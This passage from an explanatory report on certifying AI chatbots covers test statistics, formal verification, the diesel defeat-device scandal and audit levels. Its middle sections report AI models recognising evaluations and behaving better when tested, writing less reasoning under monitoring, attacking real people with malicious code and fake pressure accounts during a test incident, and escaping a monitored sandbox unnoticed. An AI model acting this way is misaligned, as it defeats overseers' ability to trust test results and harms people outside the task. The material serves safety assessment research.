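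The limit these arguments set depends on the kind of software. Butler and Finelli note an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. Similarly, an assessor can test a chatbot faster by running many conversations in parallel. At 30 seconds each and 100 at a time, 300,000 conversations take about 25 hours. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in a billion would need 3 billion conversations, which would take almost 29 years at the same speed.

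Looking back on their original paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini write that faster computers make very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the test equipment and the scoring then matter more. For chatbots, the weak point is often the grader. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the idea that the original paper set a numerical limit on what anyone can show. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget.

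Regulated industries still use statistical testing despite these arguments. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends it, most strongly for the systems with the strictest requirements. The standard also recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) suggests that the calculation is useful even then, because writing out the probabilistic argument can expose an outlandish claim and lead to a more modest one that evidence can support.

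### Test miles for self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

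Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has almost reached the lower figure. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The figures imply about 3 such crashes instead of about 58. An independent study of about 50 million of these miles, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes of all kinds per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

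This is consistent with Kalra and Paddock, who wrote that a few million miles could be enough to demonstrate a low rate of injuries or crashes, because these are much more common than deaths. At the national death rate they used, 271 million miles would produce only about three deaths, so it is still hard to conclude much about deaths alone. Waymo also collected these miles while carrying passengers, whereas the original problem was how to demonstrate safety before release. And if the company updated its software during that time, the total covers several versions, some of which are no longer in use.

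The experience suggests a practical compromise of measuring a more common kind of harm and releasing the product gradually. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes introducing a new type of self-driving vehicle on a small scale, then expanding if no surprises occur, as common practice. It also mentions "conservative Bayesian inference", a method of combining earlier evidence with failure-free driving without overstating safety.

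Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough idea of how fast to expand a chatbot's release. After 300,000 clean conversations, a bank with no other evidence can put the probability that the next 30,000 will all be clean at 91%. For the next 3 million, the probability falls to 9%. Gradual release limits the harm from a failure that testing missed, but the first customers bear more of the risk. It is therefore better suited to errors the bank can reverse.

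### Forecasting failures that the test did not show

A pass-or-fail count doesn't show how likely each message was to produce a harmful reply. Two messages may both get safe replies in a test, even if one has a 1 in 100 chance of a harmful reply and the other 1 in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance, which they call the "elicitation probability". They use the riskiest messages in a small test to forecast how risky the riskiest messages will be in a much larger release.

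Jones and colleagues' method relies on the highest elicitation probability rising in a regular way as the number of messages grows. Suppose the riskiest of 100 messages has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. If it shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in messages, it will be about 2.7 for the riskiest of 10,000 and about 1.8 for the riskiest of 100,000. The last figure is a probability of 1.7%, high enough for one persistent user to trigger the failure, although a test with one reply per message would probably have shown nothing. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test, not just two.

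They tested this on requests for how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 messages to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a certificate with a fixed limit, but it is good enough to warn a developer that a larger release will probably produce failures.

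Small risks accumulate across many messages. If each of a million messages has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%. Jones and colleagues can also forecast this total risk.

The forecasts depend on several assumptions:

- The test messages come from the same population as the messages after release. New kinds of use break this assumption.
- Users do not adapt. An attacker who learns from each refusal is not drawing messages at random.
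- The test is large enough to show how the extremes behave. If one rare type of message is far more dangerous than the others and none appeared in the test, the line will miss it.
- The tester can measure very small probabilities. Most of the experiments read them directly from the model's internal calculations for one specific harmful answer, which an outside assessor may not have access to.

The researchers also checked forecasts only for releases up to 1,000 times larger than the test. They expect the method to work at larger scales, but forecasting from 1,000 messages to a billion would extrapolate much further than they could verify.

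An alternative is to make failures more common in the test and then correct for it. For some messages, harmful replies appear only after 10,000 or more attempts, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). The paper therefore generates replies with a second model that is more likely to misbehave, and weights each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model is to write it. Suppose that the second model writes a certain leak once in 100 attempts and the original writes it once in a million. Each occurrence then counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. If the leak appears 10 times in 1,000 attempts, the estimate is

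10 × (1/10,000) / 1,000 = 1 in a million

This technique, called importance sampling, can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. But it works only if the second model also produces the kinds of failure that the original is prone to. If the original sometimes leaks data through a badly formatted table and the second model almost never does, the estimate will probably be too low, and testers won't be able to detect the error from the results.

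*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also steers a model towards harmful replies, but uses those replies to calculate a lower bound on the probability of harm. Ordinary sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero, because a well-trained model rarely produces a harmful reply. Steering gives a higher bound that is still mathematically rigorous, so it could justify refusing a certificate. To grant one, an assessor needs a rigorous upper bound, and finding some harmful replies does not show how many others there are.

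Testers can also search directly for the message most likely to cause a failure. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find failures too rare to matter in ordinary use, or miss common ones because it covered the wrong messages. It is still the better method when the bank's main concern is a determined attacker, who will also search for messages that cause failures.

### Formal verification

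The alternative to testing a "never" claim is mathematical proof. In formal verification, engineers specify exactly what a program must or must not do, then prove that it complies for every permitted input, usually with software that checks each step.

Formal proof has worked on real software. In 2009, Klein and colleagues announced a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The program had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 20 person-years. The proof assumed, among other things, that the hardware worked correctly and that the compiler correctly translated the code for the machine.

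Researchers have also verified small neural networks. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved several properties of networks for a drone collision avoidance system. Each network had 300 internal units and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. The properties were numerical, for example that the network does not advise a sharp turn in a certain range of positions and speeds. A large language model has billions of parameters and takes text as input, which makes its properties far harder to specify and prove.

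*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) argues for extending this approach to advanced AI. It proposes three components: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm. Its main argument is that tests alone cannot give strong enough assurance when a failure could be catastrophic. A proof also covers inputs that nobody thought to test, including those an attacker would choose. Users don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, because a simple program can check its steps.

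The most serious objection concerns the first two components. Nobody has a mathematical definition of "harmful advice", or a model that predicts what people will do with the advice they get. A team could define harmful advice as any reply that contains certain phrases and correctly prove that the chatbot never uses them, but the requirement would have poor coverage because the chatbot could still give the same advice in other words.

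Littlewood and Strigini raised a related objection in 1993, that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and the real product may differ from that description. They noted that proofs can also contain mistakes, though they expected better techniques to reduce these. In 2011 they added that formal methods had improved, but that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without such data, it is hard to say how much confidence a proof deserves in practice.

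The engineering effort is a further obstacle. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is manageable only if engineers design the system for it from the start. Developers don't design a language model's behaviour part by part, so there is no obvious way to divide the proof into manageable pieces.

The effort of writing proofs has become a weaker objection in the past two years. By 2026, AI systems could write long and difficult proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This could make it practical to verify ordinary software much more widely, including the software around an AI model. These advances help less with defining harm, because a proof checker cannot determine whether the specification describes what the bank's customers need.

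For now, formal verification is probably best used to restrict what the chatbot can reach. The bank could put a small program between the chatbot and the account database, and prove that every record the program returns belongs to the logged-in customer. The bank wouldn't need to define harm or prove anything about the language model. If the program is the chatbot's only source of account data and starts afresh for each customer, no message can make the chatbot reveal another customer's balance from the database.

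The proof would not cover a thief who logs in with a stolen password, or a database that lists the wrong owner for an account. It would not cover bad financial advice either, so the bank would still need thousands of test conversations and a grader that can recognise such advice.

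## Whether tested behaviour holds in use

A chatbot can pass a large, well-scored test and still behave differently with the bank's customers. It may react to being tested, the customers may do things the testers never tried, or the supplier may change the system afterwards. Regulators had similar trouble with diesel cars, and engineers have measured the gap between test results and performance on the road before and after a change in the test.

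### Diesel cars in the laboratory and on the road

Until 2017, the EU approved new cars using a fixed laboratory procedure, the New European Driving Cycle. The car stood on rollers and followed a prescribed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes, covering 11 km at an average of 34 km/h. Every car faced the same conditions, which made the results comparable but also let manufacturers know the conditions in advance.

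Volkswagen used the predictability of such tests to cheat in Europe and the United States. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of September 2015, software in the company's diesel cars tracked steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the official test, the software turned on full emissions control. On the road it reduced that control, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software, which regulators call a "defeat device".

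Researchers at West Virginia University had already noticed the discrepancy by driving three diesel cars on the road in 2013 with portable measuring equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit on rollers in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit on most routes.

The EU's limit for nitrogen oxides from diesel cars fell by 84% between 2000 and 2014, from 500 to 80 milligrams per kilometre. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, estimated in 2014 that emissions on the road had fallen by only about 40%. Much of the gap between laboratory and road emissions in Europe arose because some manufacturers had tuned their emissions controls to work well at the temperatures and speeds of the laboratory test and less well in cold weather or during hard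 acceleration. These cars could pass without detecting the test, because it covered only conditions in which their emissions were low.

In September 2017 the EU added an on-road test, Real Driving Emissions, for new types of car, and two years later for all new cars. A tester drives on public roads for 90 to 120 minutes, in town, in the country and on motorways, with measuring equipment attached to the exhaust. Traffic and weather vary, so software can't recognise the test by matching a fixed pattern. The rules at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams per kilometre. A later stage lowered this to 1.43 times, or 114 milligrams.

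Germany's environment agency estimated in 2017 that diesel cars built to Euro 6, then the newest standard, emitted 507 milligrams per kilometre on average, more than six times the limit. In 2019 the German motoring club ADAC reported that the first diesel cars approved with the on-road test emitted 76% less than earlier Euro 6 cars. The laboratory limit was 80 milligrams throughout, so a stricter limit can't explain the improvement. The new test probably explains much of it, but the scandal, the fines and the threat of city bans on diesel cars also gave manufacturers reasons to fit better equipment. The on-road test still excludes some conditions, such as temperatures below −7 °C and altitudes above 1,300 metres.

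### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the defeat device that recognised emissions tests, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it. This can happen because its training text includes descriptions of tests and its training tasks often resemble tests. Researchers measure this ability, called evaluation awareness, in three ways that give very different figures.

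In an early study, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

The choice of transcripts affects such scores. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) uses 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Chats make up 76% of the test transcripts but only 56% of the real ones, and the rest are sessions in which a model works as an agent. Labelling every chat a test and every agent session real would be right about 62% of the time on that basis alone, so it is better to compare scores for chats and agent sessions separately.

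Asking a model whether it is being tested measures its ability to recognise a test, but a model may have that ability without using it. A second method is to read the reasoning a model writes during a test and count how often it mentions that it might be being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) calls awareness measured this way "unprompted". AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute.

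The third method examines a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared this activity on 200 prompts from real use and 200 test prompts. A simple statistical rule could use it to tell the two kinds of prompt apart in every model, whatever its size. But a difference in internal activity does not prove that a model acts on it. Test prompts also tend to differ in style from real ones, and the rule may partly be detecting that difference.

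In 96% of runs in AISI's pre-release testing, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Anthropic ran an automated audit of the same model, in which an investigator examined the model's internals for each transcript and a judge scored the findings, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In 43% of transcripts, the judge found that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made.

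The table adds two figures for an earlier model, Mythos 5, from AISI's investigation of an incident in July 2026.

| Model | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | Runs in which its reasoning considered an evaluation | 96% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Transcripts in which internal signs of awareness were linked to a choice | 43% |
| Mythos 5 | Runs in which its reasoning considered a test of its alignment | 2% |
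| Mythos 5 | Answers that identified a test of alignment when asked afterwards | 45% |

Mythos 5 could be described as almost unaware or as aware nearly half the time, depending on the method. The jump from 2% to 96% also compares different tests, so it is weaker evidence of a trend than it appears. Anthropic's measure is more useful for judging the trend because the company applied it to several models. The results were 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

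Counting remarks in a model's reasoning may also become less reliable. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For the earlier models, the figure was about six minutes. A future model could therefore recognise a test and leave no written trace of having done so. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

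### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model that recognises every test is not a problem for an assessor if it behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. cheema calls this consistency "evaluation invariance" and criticises Anthropic for publishing little about how much awareness of being tested changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

The simplest experiment is to tell a model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports doing this with a task that tempts models to cheat. Telling the model, in one added line, that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task, and the author calls the work very tentative. Fable 5.2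 also almost never cheated in most of the author's traps but did cheat on an ordinary programming task that was not designed as one, a pattern that should worry assessors.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports experiments in which removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it.

But test results can also make a system look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models, acting as agents, responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, reports that the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, and that the real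 situations came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference to its performance. Telling it the test's correct objective shifted its performance substantially, and telling it an incorrect objective shifted it in the opposite direction. The models that most often stated a wrong objective had the largest gaps between test and use. A model might, for example, mistake a test of caution for a test of persistence and ignore a warning it would have heeded when working for a customer.

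The experiment is more convincing than the comparison with real use, because it kept the test the same and changed only the description. Situations in real use may have been easier than the test, even if the researchers tried to match them. An assessor would do better to run part of the test several times with different apparent purposes, because taking a fixed amount off every good score can't correct for awareness. If the failure rate depends strongly on the purpose, the certificate should not give a single figure.

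A rough calculation gives the size of the problem in the worst case. Suppose that the bank's chatbot completes 3,000 test conversations without a leak, that it suspects a test in 96% of them, and that it always behaves well when it does. Only the other 120 conversations are then informative about customers who arouse no suspicion. By the zero-failure formula, the upper limit on the leak rate for those customers is

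3 / 120 = 2.5%

instead of 0.1%. The true effect is probably smaller. A model may mention the possibility of a test and carry on exactly as it would have done anyway, and the 96% comes from a different kind of test. Some models also suspect a test during real use, in which case their good behaviour would carry over.

### The UK AI Security Institute's July incident

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times using several models with fewer safety filters than usual and access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of those runs an agent acted without authorisation against real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the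 maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. If it attacked only because it believed this, clearer information might have stopped it. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relied on just before submitting the code, and inserted up to 16 details suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, with another program imitating the internet so that nobody could be hurt.

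The additions did not reduce the attack rate. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every observed run. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" had much more effect, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

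The replay makes missing information an unlikely explanation for the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", because its invalid arguments always favoured the conclusion that let it continue. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI assistant that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. However, the replay was itself a simulation, so the model may have given less weight to the added statements. The evidence also comes only from cybersecurity tasks.

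The gap between answers and actions is the more general finding for an assessor. Six of the seven models in the replay frequently attacked in circumstances where they had answered that an attack would harm real people. Asking the bank's chatbot whether it may disclose a balance to a customer's husband therefore does not test whether it would disclose the balance to him.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did so. Anthropic's models have apparently improved a great deal since Mythos 5, but the newer ones were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, and the researchers could not tell how much of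 the improvement came from that. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The 32% result for GPT-6 Astra may instead be too high. In 89% of its runs, the model stated that its tool results were fabricated, and a model that thinks nothing is real may attack more freely than it would on the real internet. Suspecting a simulation can thus bias the measurement in the opposite direction from suspecting a test of one's conduct.

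GPT-5.5's clean result also might not hold in a setting with fewer obstacles. When the model stopped short of an attack, the main reason in its written reasoning was that the attack would be difficult in practice, whereas Opus 5's reason was mostly that it would be harmful or out of scope. A buyer could not see this risk from the pass rate alone.

Good test results are still useful evidence. A rate of 0% is better news than 60%, and the newer models may be safer. But the July incident is a reason to give bad results more weight than good ones when a model suspects a test. A model that attacks in a simulation might also mistake real people for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 did, so its belief that the setting was artificial is a poor excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Good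 behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence, at least until somebody has measured whether the suspicion affects how it behaves.

### Tests built from real conversations

The on-road test worked for cars partly because it was hard to distinguish from ordinary driving. The nearest equivalent for AI is to build tests from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes recent conversations with personal identifiers removed, keeps the beginning of each one and has a new model continue it. The bank's test plan already does much the same by replaying conversations from last quarter's logs.

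Such tests can still look artificial. When agents use tools, the assessor has to imitate the tools' replies to avoid touching real accounts. According to Gonzales, OpenAI warns that a model can notice inconsistencies in these replies, and that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* points out that many serious risks arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do, so a model given such work could reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the details are.

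Conversation logs also go out of date. OpenAI took about 100,000 public conversations from an older collection, had five of its models write new final replies, and graded the replies for 19 kinds of unwanted behaviour. It compared the resulting rates with its best estimates of the rates in current use, because people now use chatbots for different things and older conversations may not provoke the same failures.

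A small new use can have a large effect on the overall rate. Suppose that the chatbot fails in 1 of 10,000 conversations of the kinds the assessor sampled. After release, customers start to photograph letters from the bank and ask what they mean. These conversations make up only 2% of the total, but the chatbot fails in 1 of 50 of them. The overall rate is then

0.98 × 0.01% + 0.02 × 2% ≈ 0.05%

That is five times the rate in the test, even though the chatbot has not changed and does not recognise tests. The bank would learn more from a separate figure for the new kind of conversation than from the average.

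Safeguards that pass a fixed set of tests often fail against attackers who adapt to them, and every system AISI had tested by December 2025 could still be bypassed in some way, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

### Auditing one system and using another

Even a perfectly realistic test applies only to the system the assessor tested. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an auditor can assess that system correctly but still misjudge the risk. They call these "abstraction errors" because the auditor treats a part as if it were the whole.

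Examining a supplier's most visible product and overlooking the others has been called "portfolio blindness". The supplier may offer its standard chatbot for audit but sell banks a version adapted for them. The supplier's staff may also use an internal version with access to far more data than any customer's version.

"Configuration drift" can mislead an auditor even if the model is identical. The system's filters, the documents the model can search and the rules that send some questions to a different model can all change. An auditor might test a trial copy with a strict filter, while customers get a looser one because the strict one blocked too many harmless questions. The auditor's findings would be accurate for the trial copy but might not hold for the version customers use.

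An auditor can also examine every part of a system and miss a danger that arises only when the parts are combined. A chatbot that safely answers questions about payments may do harm once the supplier connects it to a tool that makes payments. Brundage and colleagues add that, conversely, strong controls around a model with worrying tendencies can keep the risk low.

The remaining error concerns security. The supplier may protect its public service well, with passwords and limits on use, but leave its stored models exposed. A thief who copies one can run it without the filters that the auditor tested.

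Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should look at the company as a whole. They argue from examples rather than a count of audits that went wrong, so it is unclear how common each error is. A broad audit would help with stolen models and internal versions, but the bank also needs narrower confirmation that the tested configuration is the one its customers use. The supplier can record exact identifiers for the tested model, instructions, filters and tools, and give the bank the same list for the live service. The assessor can then compare the two lists.

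### Sites that change faster than anyone can audit them

Web accessibility assessors have faced rapid change for longer than AI assessors. In a 2020 draft, W3C described large websites that change almost continuously, perhaps with thousands of page updates per second. At 1,000 updates per second, a ten-day audit would miss 864 million updates. What a page shows also depends on who is logged in, where they are and which browser they use, and outsiders such as sellers or commenters add their own content. An expert has to check some accessibility criteria by eye, so nobody can verify every version of every page.

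W3C suggests controlling the parts that the pages are built from. A shop's pages are much more likely to be accessible if they use a few templates that an expert has checked and images from a library with good descriptions. Programmers can also test each step of the publishing process separately and then together. W3C acknowledges that none of this guarantees a site without defects.

A chatbot supplier can copy only part of this approach. The program that controls access to the account database resembles a template, because the supplier can check it once and then leave it alone. But a small change to the language model's training or instructions can affect replies on subjects that seem unrelated, so an assessor can't safely limit the retest to what the supplier meant to change.

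### Which changes should void a certificate

Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings list the assumptions they depend on and expire automatically when an important one no longer holds. For example, the certificate for the bank's chatbot could list the model version, tools, languages and permitted uses.

If every change voided the certificate, though, the supplier would have a reason to postpone security repairs, and a service with weekly updates would rarely be certified. The consequence should depend on what the change can affect:

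| Change | Reasonable consequence |
|---|---|
| New model, or further training of the present one | Behavioural findings lapse until the assessor repeats the full test |
| New tool, or access to new data | Findings lapse for every harm the tool makes possible, and the assessor tests the combination |
| New instructions, filters or routing rules | The supplier repeats the automated tests before release, and the assessor checks the results |
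| New language, customer group or purpose | The certificate stays valid for the old uses and does not cover the new one |
| Serious incident, or a failure rate above the stated limit | The issuer suspends the certificate and investigates |
| Urgent security repair | The supplier installs it at once and retests within a fixed number of days |
| New colours or logo | No effect |

The AI Act's corresponding trigger is a "substantial modification", which leaves more to interpretation than a list agreed in advance.

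Repeating the test is easier for a chatbot than for a car, since an assessor can run 300,000 conversations in about a day. Human review of the replies the grader flags is more likely to cause delays. A supplier that plans frequent updates could reduce this work by keeping the grader and most of the test conversations fixed, so that reviewers look mainly at replies that have changed.

The bank also needs to find out about changes, including updates by the company that provides the underlying model. It could detect many of these updates by sending the same few hundred test messages every day, using the ones suggested earlier for catching a substituted model, and checking whether the pattern of replies shifts. If it does, the bank would still need a proper retest to learn whether failures had become more common.

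### Comparing failures in tests and in use

Once the chatbot is in service, the bank can compare its failure rate with the rate in the test. Suppose the assessor found 2 failures in 10,000 test conversations, and the bank then finds 60 in 100,000 customer conversations. The rates are 0.02% and 0.06%, so the chatbot appears to fail three times as often in use as in the test.

Two failures are too few to support that conclusion. The 95% interval for the failure rate in the test runs from about 0.002% to 0.07%, which includes the rate in use. Comparing the two rates directly gives a similar answer. If the true rates were equal, we would expect one in eleven of the 62 failures, or between five and six, to occur in the test. Two or fewer would occur there by chance about 7% of the time. The bank has reason to look further, but not yet to accuse anybody.

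With 20 failures in 100,000 test conversations, the test rate would still be 0.02%, but its interval would narrow to about 0.012% to 0.031%. It would no longer overlap the interval for the rate in use, which is about 0.046% to 0.077%. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 comparisons. A supplier that runs a small test can dismiss a bad record in use as compatible with its results, which is another reason to insist on a large test.

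These intervals assume that failures are independent and that the assessor and the bank count them in the same way, but the assessor's grader may be better than the bank's monitor. If the monitor catches only half of the failures, the true rate in use is 0.12%, six times the test rate. The monitor may also miss the worst cases. In one of AISI's simulated tests, an AI agent had to get out of a restricted environment while a monitor watched only its actions. When Mythos 5.2 made a real attempt, it got out unnoticed 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The test used a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, in the least protected of the environments. Still, a low rate of detected failures can mean either that the system behaves well or that the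 monitor misses failures.

When the gap is real, the bank can look for the cause by repeating each failed conversation many times, since the replies vary. If the certified version also fails in the assessor's test environment, the original sample probably had too few conversations like these. If only the current version fails there, an update is the likely cause. If neither fails, the live service's filters or data may differ from those in the test environment, or the model may be responding to signs of a test. The assessor can separate these two explanations by copying the live configuration exactly and then removing the signs of a test one at a time.

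## Choosing a testing regime

No single check strengthens all four links between a certificate and less harm. Coding incidents against a standard shows which harms its requirements leave out, for example, but doesn't help an assessor find defects. Buyers and regulators have to combine several checks:

| Link | Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Code recorded incidents against the requirements | A few weeks of staff time | Misses harms that nobody recorded |
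| Coverage | Panel of affected users | Recruiting and paying participants | Misses rare harms and harms to outsiders |
| Efficacy | Compare test scores with later harm | Years of incident and usage data | The product may have changed before the results arrive |
| Detection | Planted defects | Building flawed products that look normal | Assessors may learn to find only the planted kinds |
| Detection | Re-checks | About a fifth more testing, if a second team repeats 20% of it | The second team may miss the same defects |
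| Detection | Independent assignment and payment | The full price of proper audits, perhaps through a levy | Needs legal powers and enough qualified auditors |
| Transfer | Unannounced tests | Customer accounts and a little staff time | Unsafe for actions that could hurt real people |
| Transfer | Field monitoring | Permanent staff and privacy safeguards | Misses whatever the monitor does not recognise |

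In the earlier hypothetical example, certification prevented about 27% of harms. Raising coverage from 60% to 70% would increase that to about 31%, and raising any other link by ten percentage points would increase it to between 30% and 31%. When the gains are this similar, the choice between them should depend on cost. The work on coverage still has to be done first, because nobody writes a test for a harm that is not on the list.

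### Four levels of assurance

An AI audit can involve three weeks of sending messages to a chatbot or several years of work inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish between such audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Some of the paper's contributors have an interest in more auditing because they work for organisations that perform or sell assessments, including UL Solutions, AI Underwriting Company, Apollo Research and METR.

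| Level and duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited: weeks to a few months | Messages to several versions of one system, with some filters switched off, and selected documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
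| 2. Moderate: months at least | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, incident records and staff interviews | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, and practice that departs from policy | Problems in areas nobody sampled, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High: several years | All models, records and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment and undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
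| 4. Very high: continuous | Also hardware checks, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques and unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if large investments began soon.

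An audit's level indicates how much confidence its conclusion deserves, even if that conclusion is unfavorable. A level 3 audit could establish with little doubt that a developer's safeguards are poor. A developer that advertises "audited at level 3" without the findings therefore gives no information about its safety.

The levels are also defined by access, time and methods, not by how many defects auditors find. Auditors with more access will probably find more, but the size of the gain matters when level 2 costs two or three times as much as level 1. An accreditor could measure the gain by giving level 1 and level 2 teams models with the same hidden flaws. If the level 2 teams found only slightly more, the regulator might do better to spend the extra money on re-checks.

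### Arguments instead of checklists

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a main claim into smaller claims until each one is small enough to support directly. For the bank's chatbot, the main claim might be that no customer can see another's balance. That claim follows if three smaller ones are true: the program in front of the database returns only the logged-in customer's records, the chatbot gets account data from nowhere else, and it keeps nothing from earlier conversations.

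Whoever writes a checklist standard decides in advance what matters, while a safety case requires the developer to explain why this particular system is safe, including why its list of dangers is complete. Safety cases suit new technology, since a checklist from last year may not mention a tool that the supplier added last month. But buyers cannot easily compare safety cases, because two of them may have little in common, whereas a checklist gives every assessor the same questions.

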